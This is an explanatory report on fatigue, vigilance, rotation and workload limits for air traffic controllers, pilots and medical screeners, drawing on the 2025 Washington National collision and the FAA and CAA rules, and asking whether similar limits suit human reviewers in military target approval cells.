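# Duty-time limits, rotation and caseload caps for safety-critical reviewers, and whether they could apply to target approval

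## Kinds of reviewer limit and the errors they are meant to prevent

Reviewer limits are rules on how long a person in safety-critical work may watch, read or approve cases, how many cases they may take, and how long they must rest between work periods. Air traffic controllers, pilots, airport X-ray screeners and the laboratory staff who read cervical smears all work under some form of these limits. The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority advises that a controller should normally work no more than two hours without a break (CAA, 2021). Armed forces now use software to propose people and places to attack, and a person decides whether to approve them. Should someone who approves air strikes have a limit too?

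A target approval cell is a group of analysts, lawyers and commanders who review proposed targets. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person, gives the cell a list of target nominations. These are people, objects or places awaiting approval for attack. An analyst compares each nomination with the intelligence behind it to check whether it identifies the right person or building and whether the information is still current. A lawyer considers whether the law permits the attack, given the expected harm to nearby civilians. A commander then approves the nomination, rejects it or sends it back for more work. Practice varies considerably between armed forces, but the task resembles a baggage screener's in that reviewers examine one case after another and have to catch the ones that are wrong.

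### What each limit counts

Most of the rules set times for work or rest. A time-on-position limit is the longest a person may work at an operational position before a break or a change of task, usually given in minutes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016) normally limits airport staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. A duty limit caps the hours on duty in a shift or over several days. The CAA advises that UK air traffic controllers be on duty for at most 10 hours in one duty period and 50 hours within six days. A rest requirement is the minimum time off between shifts. In the United States, an agreement between the controllers' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives controllers 10 hours off between shifts, and 12 hours before and after a midnight shift.

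Rotation means moving people between positions or tasks at set intervals. During the Second World War the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, adopted a drill for changing radar operators every 45 minutes, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). An operator who comes off the radar may go straight to another job, so rotation does not necessarily provide rest.

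A caseload cap limits the number of cases a reviewer may handle in one session (a batch cap) or in a day (a daily cap). In the United States, a person who reads cervical smears and similar specimens under the microscope may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The federal rule, reproduced on omb.report, describes that figure as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. The rule also provides a rough example of a review-time floor, the least time a reviewer must have for, or spend on, each case. A reader must take at least an eight-hour workday to examine the 100 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. A reader who spends one minute on an easy slide and ten on a hard one can still comply, but a floor on every case could rule out the one-minute reading.

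Some rules govern the order in which reviewers see cases. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in English breast screening in which two experts read each batch of mammograms. In the intervention group, the second expert read the batch in reverse order, so if both became careless toward the end, their lapses would affect different women's mammograms.

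### Four problems that go by the name of fatigue

People who argue for limits often use "fatigue" to mean several things at once. The legal definition for UK controllers, which the CAA repeats in its policy statement, covers reduced mental or physical capability caused by sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock or workload, and these causes call for different remedies.

Sleep loss and working when the body clock expects sleep impair reviewers before they see their first case. Researchers measure the effect with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a timer starts running on a screen. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of experiments, report moderate to large effects of sleep loss even in three-minute versions of the task, which are too short for boredom to explain much. A ten-minute break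 can't make up for a lost night's sleep, so rules on sleep set minimum hours off duty. Robards, writing for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, reports that experts who examined US air traffic controllers' schedules recommended 10 to 12 hours between shifts to allow for the body clock.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in the detection of rare signals the longer a person works, or the more cases they review, without a break. It occurs even in well-rested people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from low arousal. The paper defines arousal as a general readiness to react to anything, vigilance as attention held on one thing for a long time, and the decrement as a failure to sustain that attention. Sleepiness makes that failure more likely.

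Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to choose the easier or default option after making many decisions. A reviewer may notice a weak point in a file but let it pass because objecting takes more effort than signing. Researchers dispute how much this happens, if at all. If it does happen in a target approval cell, its effect depends largely on which answer is easier, and in a cell trying to clear a list, that may well be approval.

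A rested, conscientious reviewer can also fail for lack of time. If 200 nominations reach one reviewer in a ten-hour shift, each gets three minutes. Time per case can shrink even without instruction, because people speed up as they work. Radiologists in the Norwegian breast screening programme read faster as a session went on and found slightly fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite modelling that attributed 17% of the fall in detection to reading speed. Some of what looks like failing attention may therefore be haste, which a break does not fix if the same number of cases is waiting afterwards.

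The table sets each limit against the problem that it can plausibly reduce.

| Limit | Unit | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-on-position limit | Minutes or hours at the position | Vigilance decrement, perhaps decision fatigue | Sleep loss; time per case |
| Duty limit | Hours per shift or over several days | Sleep loss and long wakefulness | Pace within the shift |
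| Rest requirement | Hours between shifts | Sleep loss and body-clock effects | Everything during the shift |
| Rotation | Minutes or hours per task | Vigilance decrement | Decision fatigue, if the next task also consists of decisions |
| Batch cap | Cases per session | Vigilance decrement, perhaps decision fatigue | Time per case |
| Daily cap | Cases per day | Lack of time, if the length of the shift stays fixed | Rushing through the quota |
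| Review-time floor | Minutes per case | Lack of time | Whether the reviewer uses the time |
| Rule on case order | Position in the queue | None directly; it spreads late-session errors over different cases | The number of errors |

A cell could follow a two-hour limit and still give each nomination only 20 seconds. It could also allow half an hour per nomination but staff the night shift with people who had slept for only three hours.

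### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who starts to miss bad cases may have become worse at telling bad from good, or may simply want more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, keeps the two apart. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells the two kinds of case apart. Criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging one. (Medical authors use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers found, a figure that depends on both.)

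Suppose a list holds 100 nominations, 10 of them bad. Early in the shift, a reviewer flags 8 of the 10 bad nominations and mistakenly flags 18 of the 90 good ones. Later, on a similar list, the same reviewer flags 6 bad nominations and 7 good ones. Misses have doubled from two to four, but false alarms have fallen from 18 to 7, which suggests that the reviewer is applying a stricter criterion and now wants more evidence before flagging any nomination. If the reviewer's sensitivity (the ability to tell bad nominations from good ones) had fallen instead and the criterion had stayed the same, the four misses would have come with 36 false alarms.

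Sensitivity and the criterion have standard formulas, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also use. Let H be the share of bad cases the reviewer flags, F the share of good cases the reviewer flags, and z(p) the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A reviewer with a higher c needs stronger evidence before flagging a case.

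| Reviewer | Bad cases flagged (of 10) | Good cases flagged (of 90) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 8 | 18 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 6 | 7 | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 6 | 36 | 0.51 | 0 |

The stricter reviewer now gets 89 decisions out of 100 right, up from 80. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm in breast screening causes a healthy woman worry and further tests, so having fewer of them is a gain. In target approval, a mistaken flag causes delay and perhaps a lost opportunity, while missing a bad nomination can kill people who should never have been on the list.

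One explanation for a stricter criterion is that people start out expecting too many signals, learn how rare they are, and report fewer until their reports roughly match the actual number. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. A reviewer who works with software that is usually right could likewise learn that errors are rare, and a break might not undo that.

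### Wartime radar and the Mackworth clock

The belief that watchers need relief after about half an hour goes back to the hunt for German submarines. On the radar sets in Coastal Command's aircraft, a submarine showed up as a small blip, which operators sometimes spotted late or missed. Early in 1944 the command's operational research section, a group of scientists who analysed operations, looked at when in a watch the contacts came. After allowing for differences in how long watches lasted, they found that efficiency peaked at about a quarter of an hour, fell rapidly and stayed low after about 40 minutes, according to the Air Ministry history. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who cite a 1944 report from the section, put the drop at 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. They also point out that the report was brief, with little on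 method and no number of participants, so it is weak evidence for any exact figure.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth had taken up the same question in 1943 and moved it into the laboratory. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the set-up. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

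Watchers missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not recover during the two hours. Those who took the break returned to their initial level of performance. In another version, a telephone message after an hour urged the watcher to try harder, and performance rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the interruption, because they read Mackworth's work as showing that exhortation alone had no effect. Mackworth recommended that people doing such work watch for no more than 30 minutes at a time. The operational researchers reached the same figure from their radar contacts. Coastal Command, whose average watch had been well over an hour, accepted the evidence and adopted 45-minute watches.

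Psychologists have argued since 1963 about what declines. That year, according to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor measured a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman later sorted the experiments and concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds and the watcher had to compare each with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Critics reply that many watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with. When such a watcher becomes stricter, misses rise but false alarms can barely fall, so the formula gives a lower d′, the measure of sensitivity, even if the watcher can still tell the cases apart as well as before. Klein and Feltmate accept that this produces spurious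 results, but they think it goes too far to deny every loss of sensitivity.

For target approval, the nature of the task may matter more than that dispute. In Mackworth's clock test, the signal was brief and the machine set the pace, so a watcher who looked away for a second could miss it. A target nomination, however, stays on the screen until someone deals with it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no decline in cancer detection among 360 experts who read mammograms at their own pace. A reviewer with a long list and a fixed deadline has less control over the pace than those experts had, and the more the deadline determines the time spent on each case, the more the work resembles Mackworth's test.

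## Air traffic controllers: two hours on position

Air traffic controllers must handle aircraft as they arrive and cannot set their own pace. The most important event they watch for, two aircraft converging on the same point, is rare. The United States and Britain both aim to give controllers a break after two hours at a position, but they differ in how long the break must be and what happens when a tower is too short-staffed to provide it.

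### The American limits

Controllers in the United States may do at most 10 hours of operational work in a row within any 24 hours, according to an expert panel's report on fatigue, published by the FAA in April 2024. The panel wanted longer rest between shifts. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, responded at once in *Updated Fatigue Rules* (2024), ordering at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, which has most of its hours between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m. He also asked the agency's safety office to explore regulations like those for pilots and flight attendants.

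In July 2024 the FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), agreed on 12 hours off after a midnight shift as well. Under NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the 10-hour minimum also applies when controllers swap shifts, come in for overtime or stay late. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedule* (2025) added both rest requirements to the agency's standing order for air traffic facilities in January 2025.

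The two-hour limit comes from Article 33 of the FAA's collective agreement with the controllers' union, NATCA (2016). Under it, controllers "should not be required to spend more than two (2) consecutive hours" on operational duties without a break away from the operational area. The two sides later extended the agreement to July 2026, as NATCA told its members.

The wording is flexible. Supervisors are responsible for giving breaks, but breaks depend on staffing and workload, and a supervisor may call a controller back from one. If controllers at a facility routinely work more than two hours without relief, a union official and an FAA manager must meet to draw up a plan. Article 33 provides extra pay only for missed meal breaks. A controller who works from the fourth through the sixth hour of a shift without an uninterrupted half-hour to eat receives an extra 15 minutes' pay. On midnight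 shifts, the parties accept that breaks may be impossible for long periods, in which case the controller should get a break or a quieter position in the last two hours. The panel also pointed out that neither the agreement nor the FAA's order set a minimum length for a break, so a break of a few minutes could arguably satisfy the two-hour rule.

### The British limits

Britain introduced a national scheme to regulate controllers' hours in 1992 because some were working excessive hours and some shift patterns seemed likely to cause fatigue. The *Scheme for Regulation of the Hours of Civil ATCOs in the UK* limited each spell at an operational position to two hours, with a break of at least 30 minutes during the spell or at its end. At units where traffic was light and intermittent, managers could extend the spell to four hours after consulting the regulator, with the break rising to 45 minutes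 after three hours and an hour after four. These details come from a copy that Civil Air, the Australian controllers' association, later posted to argue for similar rules in Australia.

The 1992 scheme bound every provider of air traffic services directly. Under the law that replaced it, which Britain kept when it left the European Union, each provider writes its own rostering rules and submits them to the regulator. The CAA still publishes recommended values, based on those of the old scheme. A provider can adopt these without further scientific justification, but must submit any other values for approval. Providers may relax a limit at short notice to deal with an unforeseen problem, but they must report the change within 24 hours, and the regulator reviews every case.

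The recommended values, in force since March 2022, keep the two-hour spell and the four-hour exception but add stricter limits for early shifts. According to the CAA, a controller whose shift starts before 6 a.m. should work no more than 90 minutes at a time, and one who starts between 6:00 and 6:29 should work no more than 90 minutes in the first spell.

| | United States | Britain (recommended values) |
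|---|---|---|
| Time on position | 2 hours, staffing and workload permitting | 2 hours; 4 at quiet units; 1.5 on the earliest shifts |
| Length of break | No minimum in the 2016 agreement | 30 minutes after 2 hours; 60 after 4 |
| Longest shift | 10 hours of operational work | 10 hours of duty; 8 on early starts |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours; 12 before and after a midnight shift | 12 hours; 11 once in 30 days if the controller agrees |
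| If time on position runs over | Union and FAA managers meet if it is routine | Provider reports each exception to the regulator |

The exception for quiet units is based on the assumption that light traffic is easier on the controller. That is true of workload but doubtful for vigilance, because a controller with little to do must still notice the rare conflict. The American panel warned that low workload can cause boredom and expose sleepiness that a busy controller would not feel, leading to lapses of attention. Controllers in a quiet tower at four in the morning may therefore need the shorter spell more than those in a busy tower at noon.

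### What it takes to run a rotation

Two hours on and 30 minutes off requires five people for every four positions. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carl and Dee are at their positions while Eve is on a break. Eve comes back and relieves Ana, who rests for half an hour and then relieves Ben, who later relieves Carl, and so on. One controller is relieved every 30 minutes, and each works for two hours between breaks. All five must be qualified on all four positions for this rotation to work.

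If *w* is the working spell and *b* the break, *k* positions need *k*(1 + *b*/*w*) people, rounded up. With two hours on and 30 minutes off, four positions need five people and a single position needs two, so breaks add proportionally more staff at small units. Four hours on and one hour off gives the same ratio, so the longer spell allowed at quiet units halves the number of handovers but does not reduce the number of people.

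That is the number in the building at any moment. The CAA suggests the formula *C* = *ND*/(365 − *R*) for the number of controllers a unit must employ, *C*. *N* is the number who must come in each day, *D* the number of days a year the unit is open, and *R* the number of days a year each controller is away. In the CAA's example, a unit keeps two positions open from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day. Two controllers work early, two work late and two provide relief, so *N* is 6. With *R* at 120 days, *C* is 6 × 365 / 245, or 8.9, so the unit needs nine controllers. Without the relief duties it would need six, so breaks account for a third of the staff. The CAA's figure does not allow for sickness.

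Every change of controller also requires a relief briefing. While traffic keeps moving, the outgoing controller has to explain which aircraft are on the frequency, which instructions the pilots have yet to carry out and which pair of aircraft needs watching. The incoming controller has to build the same mental picture before accepting responsibility. Cutting the time on position from two hours to one, with breaks shortened in proportion, would double the number of briefings and so the number of chances to leave something out. At the start of a shift, the CAA allows up to 15 minutes for handover without counting them toward the incoming controller's duty time.

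When a facility has no spare controller, the supervisor can combine positions, so that one person handles the traffic of two. Facilities do this routinely at night, when traffic is light, so that more controllers can sleep at home. But the panel treated combined positions during the day as a sign of too few staff, along with overtime and supervisors who fill in as controllers. A facility that combines positions could keep every controller within the two-hour limit and still overload them by giving each one more aircraft to handle.

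Controllers are least assured of a break on midnight shifts. The FAA requires a facility to keep at least two controllers working until 90 minutes into the shift or 1:30 a.m., whichever is later. The panel found no clear rationale for this threshold. After that, two controllers often take turns, one working all the positions while the other rests. If one calls in sick and nobody can fill in, the other may get no break.

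### What the 2024 panel found

Whitaker had asked for the panel in December 2023. Its members, all specialists in sleep and fatigue, finished in ten weeks. They visited four facilities, held about 25 meetings and interviews, and analysed the work hours and days off of more than 10,000 controllers in January 2024. They made 58 suggestions and urged the FAA to act quickly on four.

One priority was to replace the "2-2-1" schedule, which controllers call the rattler. It has two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift. Start times move earlier through the week, so controllers have to sleep at ever earlier hours and start the midnight shift after a short rest. The panel also wanted the longer rest between shifts that Whitaker then ordered, and a way to detect and stop schedules that broke the existing rules. The remaining priority was to combine the hour limits and the agency's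 fatigue risk management system, its programme for monitoring and reducing fatigue, in a single scheme.

CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024) cites a 2001 survey of controllers from the panel's report. Controllers linked half of their mistakes at work to fatigue, mostly because of their schedules, and more than three-quarters had caught themselves about to doze off on the job. A third had fallen asleep while driving, most often after the midnight shift. The answers are self-reported and more than two decades old, and they don't show how many mistakes an extra hour or two of rest would prevent, but they suggest that sleep was a serious problem.

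The panel was less sure about the two-hour limit. Its members called the limit important because attention declines with time on task, but they suggested that the FAA reassess it. They thought the right figure might be shorter or longer given today's technology and traffic, and might vary by facility and time of day. They cited Mackworth's 1948 paper, in which watchers got worse after half an hour. That result supports relief in general but cannot explain a limit four times as long. The panel also couldn't tell whether the FAA's rules and programmes were reducing fatigue, since it found little sign that anyone had evaluated them. Two hours looks like a reasonable compromise between attention, staffing and the drawbacks of handovers, but it isn't a threshold that researchers have found in controllers' work.

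The union's main worry was staffing. It warned that the new policy would be "nothing more than window dressing" if the FAA used mandatory overtime to fill the gaps left by longer rest, according to Air Freight News. The July 2024 agreement partly addressed this concern. The FAA promised to reduce traffic when the new rules left a shift understaffed, and to stop requiring controllers to work overtime on more than two consecutive sets of days off. The panel's members welcomed the agreement and said it would significantly address the risks they had identified, Robards reports.

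Hour limits will miss some tired people, so both countries also expect controllers to report their own fatigue. In Britain, the CAA reminds licence holders that they must stop work and tell their employer if they doubt they can work safely. American controllers can declare themselves too fatigued to work, but the panel feared that some would not, because a review committee can reject a fatigue report and leave the controller open to discipline. A controller working a midnight shift alone may be unable to stop, even when entitled to, because no one is there to take over.

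### Naps and the length of a break

Longer rest at home helps, but a controller may still be sleepy in the early morning hours. The panel described sleep as the best remedy for lost sleep, ahead of caffeine or a walk. But the FAA's order prohibited sleep during any period when duties were assigned, and the panel thought this might discourage controllers from sleeping even on their breaks.

In July 2024, the FAA and the union agreed to allow naps during authorised breaks on midnight shifts, once controllers had been trained on being fully alert before returning to work. They also agreed to set a minimum length for rest breaks on every kind of shift, with recommendations due by the end of that year.

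The FAA did not change the order until 2026. *Relief Periods* (2026), an FAA notice that took effect on 6 August, forbids supervisors to let anyone sleep "within operational areas where the control and separation of aircraft occurs". The ban now covers only those areas, so controllers may nap in a break room when staffing and workload permit. The background to the notice mentions the 2024 plan for a minimum break length, but the notice sets no minimum.

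The length of a break matters because a controller who has just woken up needs time to become fully alert. In 2010 a working group recommended breaks of two and a half hours on midnight shifts, partly because a supervisor can recall a controller at any point. A controller who is woken by a recall and sent straight back to the radar may be less alert than one who did not nap.

### The collision at Washington National

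On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigated the crash, examined the control tower and found a gap in the two-hour rule.

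One controller was handling both the airport's arrivals and departures and the helicopters passing through, which the tower treats as separate positions when fully staffing them. Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the tower had kept the positions combined for more than five hours before the collision. In 2016 tower policy required that the helicopter position "must be open", but by 2024 it required only that the two positions "should normally be decombined". Investigators found enough controllers on duty that night to staff both positions, so a shortage of people was not the reason for combining them.

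Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, the controller was handling about ten aircraft and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter left the area and the load seemed manageable. Ninety seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions. An automatic alert warned of the conflict about 26 seconds before impact. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter briefly pressed a microphone switch, which blocked part of that instruction. The crew replied that they had the aircraft in sight.

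The operations supervisor was responsible for separating the positions. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor. He later told investigators that they did not need a second controller because they had only one helicopter at a time, but the controller was handling five shortly before the collision. He did not remember the alert. The board concluded that his long time on position and his complacency had probably made him less alert, and so less able to judge the risk.

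Controllers' breaks were "closely monitored and strictly enforced", Homendy told Congress, but the union's agreement did not cover supervisors, some of whom oversee a tower for a whole shift without comparable relief. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) recommended that the FAA set time-on-position limits for supervisors, which local managers could adapt to their staffing (recommendation A-26-8). A target approval cell could make the same omission if it limited its analysts' hours but not its commander's.

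There is little evidence that the supervisor's alertness had fallen. The board cited one experiment on the point, by Thackray and Touchstone in 1989, in a simulated control room. After more than 90 minutes on the task, people took longer to notice complicated conflicts, such as two planes flying the same route at the same height. Supervisors watch for conflicts, but they also decide how to use the staff, which the experiment did not test. Nobody measured this supervisor's alertness, so investigators inferred it from his hours and from what he had failed to notice. A fully alert supervisor who had seen the combined position work all afternoon might also have kept it combined.

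The board also concluded that the supervisor was unlikely to have been fatigued, judging by his sleep and how long he had been awake, so longer rest between shifts would probably not have helped him. This conclusion is consistent with the board's finding about his time on position, since even rested people get worse at watching the longer they do it.

Habit may have mattered as much as tiredness. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, wrote that controllers at the airport regularly let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye. Because this had worked so many times, the controller expected it to work again. Conflict alerts were also common there, and Wilson was concerned that controllers had become desensitised to them. A new supervisor every two hours would bring the same expectations.

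The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first among the causes the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The board also blamed the agency's failure to review its routes and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, and the tower team's workload with the positions combined. The board did not list the supervisor's time on position as a cause or contributing factor.

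A two-hour limit would have put a fresh supervisor in charge before the collision, who might have noticed the traffic building up. A rule requiring the tower to separate the positions above a set number of aircraft would have addressed the workload more directly. The board recommended a risk assessment tool to help supervisors make such decisions, and a requirement that they log each combination of a position with local control and the reason for it (A-26-40). It did not propose a fixed number of aircraft.

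The ALERT Act, a House bill, covered both the limit and the log. The NTSB read the bill as implementing the logging requirement but only allowing the FAA to review how long supervisors work at their position. The board objected that the FAA could already do that, and that relief for supervisors was at least as important as relief for controllers. The FAA's August 2026 notice on relief periods makes supervisors responsible for stopping other people from sleeping in the control room, but adds no limit on the supervisors' own time there.

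## Pilots and military crews: duty and rest limits

A control tower with a spare controller can relieve one who is tired, but an airline flight with the usual two pilots can't replace either of them until it lands. The rules for pilots therefore set the maximum length of the working day before it begins.

Since January 2014, US passenger airlines have followed one set of duty and rest rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 117—Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022) (Part 117). Congress ordered the FAA to write the rules in 2010, the year after a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people. The NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause of that crash, but it urged the FAA to address pilot fatigue. The evidence of fatigue was stronger in a 2004 crash at Kirksville, Missouri, which killed 13. The board concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the two pilots, who had rested too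 little, started early and flown several legs in a long day.

According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which explains the new regulations, the old ones effectively let pilots work up to 16 hours a day, regardless of the time of day.

### Start time and number of flights

Part 117 limits duty on any working day that includes flying. The "flight duty period" starts when the airline requires the pilot to report and ends when the aircraft parks after the last flight, so three hours spent waiting for a late aircraft count in full. Its maximum length depends on when the pilot starts and how many flights the airline has scheduled. These are some of the limits for crews without spare pilots, from *Table B to Part 117—Flight Duty Period* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

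| Start of duty | 2 flights | 4 flights | 6 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–3:59 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 5:00–5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 7:00–11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 5:00–9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 11:00–11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A pilot in Los Angeles who reports at 6 p.m. for four flights must park the last aircraft within 11 hours, by 5 a.m. If the airline schedules six flights instead, the limit falls to nine hours and the pilot must finish by 3 a.m. A separate rule caps flying time at nine hours for that start time.

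The table uses the time on the pilot's body clock. A pilot counts as having adjusted to a new region after 72 hours there or 36 hours off. Suppose the same pilot has just arrived from Tokyo and has had neither. The airline must then use the time in Tokyo, where it is already mid-morning, and subtract half an hour from the limit in the table. For four flights that gives 12 and a half hours, which is longer than the limit for a colleague who lives in Los Angeles and will be flying through the night.

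If something unforeseen happens before takeoff, the captain and the airline may agree to extend the duty-day limit by up to two hours. They may extend it by more than 30 minutes only once before the pilot's next long rest, and the airline must report any extension of that length to the FAA within ten days. If the cause was within the airline's control, it must also say what it will fix and fix it within 30 days. Once in the air, the crew may exceed the limit for as long as it takes to land safely.

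The FAA counts flights because takeoffs and landings demand the most work from pilots and are the most critical for safety. This is the closest Part 117 comes to a caseload cap, but it falls well short of one, because the rule shortens the duty day for busier schedules without setting a maximum number of flights. The last column of the full table covers seven flights "or more", so a pilot who starts at 8 a.m. has 11 and a half hours whether the airline schedules seven flights or nine.

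On long flights an airline can carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping. With four pilots and bunks, a crew that starts in the morning may be on duty for up to 19 hours. The pilot who will land the aircraft must have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty, and the crew may make no more than three flights.

### The evidence for the hours

The FAA justified shorter duty days mainly with accident records. Folkard and Tucker reviewed three studies of general workplace accidents and found that risk rose increasingly steeply after about the eighth or ninth hour, and was more than twice as high in the twelfth hour as in the eighth. Goode compared the duty periods of pilots who had accidents with those of all pilots. Duty periods of 10 to 12 hours were 1.7 times as common among the accident pilots, and those of 13 hours or more were over 5.5 times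 as common.

Neither comparison proves that the hours caused the accidents. A pilot may reach a thirteenth hour because of bad weather or a mechanical fault, which are themselves dangerous. Studies of truck drivers also found that risk rose with hours worked, but less sharply. The records are good evidence for having a limit, but weaker evidence for any particular figure in the table. Part 117 still allows a 14-hour duty from a mid-morning start, even though a duty that long falls in Goode's worst band. The FAA accepted this because people are naturally most alert during those hours.

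### Rest, weekly limits and fitness to fly

Before each duty period, the pilot must have at least 10 hours off, including eight uninterrupted hours in which to sleep. The 10 hours begin when the airline releases the pilot, so they include the journey to the hotel. A pilot who sees that a late shuttle bus will cut into the eight hours must tell the airline and can't report for duty until after getting the full rest.

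Longer limits deal with tiredness that builds up over days:

- at least 30 consecutive hours off in every seven days
- no more than 60 hours of flight duty in seven days, or 190 in 28 days
- no more than 100 hours of flying in 28 days, or 1,000 in a year

A separate rule limits pilots to three nights in a row of work through the early morning hours, or five if the airline provides at least two hours each night in a place to sleep. The FAA took both figures from computer models of fatigue, in which performance fell markedly after the third night unless the pilot could nap.

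Hours off don't guarantee sleep, so pilots must also affirm before each flight that they are fit for duty. The airline may not assign a pilot who reports being too tired to fly safely, and it must not let a pilot continue after reporting this partway through the day. The FAA first proposed that airlines check each pilot's fitness independently, but it dropped the idea. The rule therefore leaves much to pilots' own judgement, even though the FAA lists a reduced ability to assess risk among the symptoms of fatigue.

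### Fatigue risk management systems and the European rules

An airline can apply to exceed a limit under a fatigue risk management system, but it must show the FAA that the system is at least as safe as the ordinary rule. The system must include a written policy, training, fatigue reporting by crews, continuous fatigue monitoring, incident reporting and an evaluation of the results. An airline might measure how pilots sleep and react on one long route, then ask for an extra hour on that route alone. The FAA acknowledged that such a system could in theory justify even a 30-hour duty period for a crew with relief pilots, a length it otherwise considered unsafe. The NTSB wanted these systems to supplement hour limits, not replace them.

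European law uses the same two inputs, start time and number of flights. Britain kept the European table when it left the European Union, and it appears in the UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.205 Flight duty period (FDP)*. A crew making one or two flights may be on duty for up to 13 hours from a morning start and 11 from an overnight one. The rules for nights go further than the American ones in two respects. The UK CAA's *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* caps the number of flights at four per duty on consecutive nights, and it requires airlines to actively manage fatigue on night duties of more than 10 hours. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since concluded from a large study that fixed limits alone don't prevent high fatigue on night flights. According to the *Study of EU flight-duty time limits and rest requirements* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), researchers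 on a follow-up project recommended extending active management to all duties of 10 hours or more, day or night. They also wanted pilots to be able to nap in the cockpit before they became tired, because the rules had allowed naps only for unexpected fatigue.

### Why the FAA left out cargo airlines

The FAA first proposed the same limits for every large airline because it considered the causes of fatigue universal. Its final rule made the limits voluntary for cargo-only flights. Crews on those flights could stay under the older regulations, which allow some of them a 16-hour duty day regardless of when it starts.

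The FAA left cargo airlines out of the new limits because of cost. It estimated that applying the limits to them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal accident would bring a benefit of $20 million to $33 million, depending on the size of the crew. The benefit was small because a cargo aircraft carries few people. Even for passenger airlines, the FAA's main estimate put the benefits at $376 million, slightly below the $390 million cost, and it argued that benefits it could not quantify made up the difference.

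The Independent Pilots Association, which represents pilots at UPS, sued the FAA. While preparing its defence, the FAA discovered errors in its cost figures and asked the court to let it redo them. The new estimates, in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014), made the case for including cargo look even weaker, putting the cost at about $452 million and the benefit at between $3 million and $10 million. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the suit in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). The court found it reasonable for the agency to weigh costs, since Congress had not told it to ignore them, and did not have to decide whether a 16-hour night was safe.

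Critics disputed both the costs and the benefits in the calculation. According to Post & Parcel's *Tighter US pilot safety rules leave cargo operators exempt*, the union pointed out that the cargo airlines had supplied the original cost figures and that companies tend to overstate the cost of rules they want to avoid. On the benefits, Deborah Hersman, then chair of the NTSB, objected that "a tired pilot is a tired pilot", whatever the aircraft is carrying. *Mitigating Fatigue for All-Cargo Pilots*, by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), quotes her and adds that cargo crews share airports and airspace with passenger flights and often fly at night. ALPA's president, Jason Ambosi, also cited an elevated accident rate among cargo flights in a statement from the Office of Rep. John Garamendi (2026).

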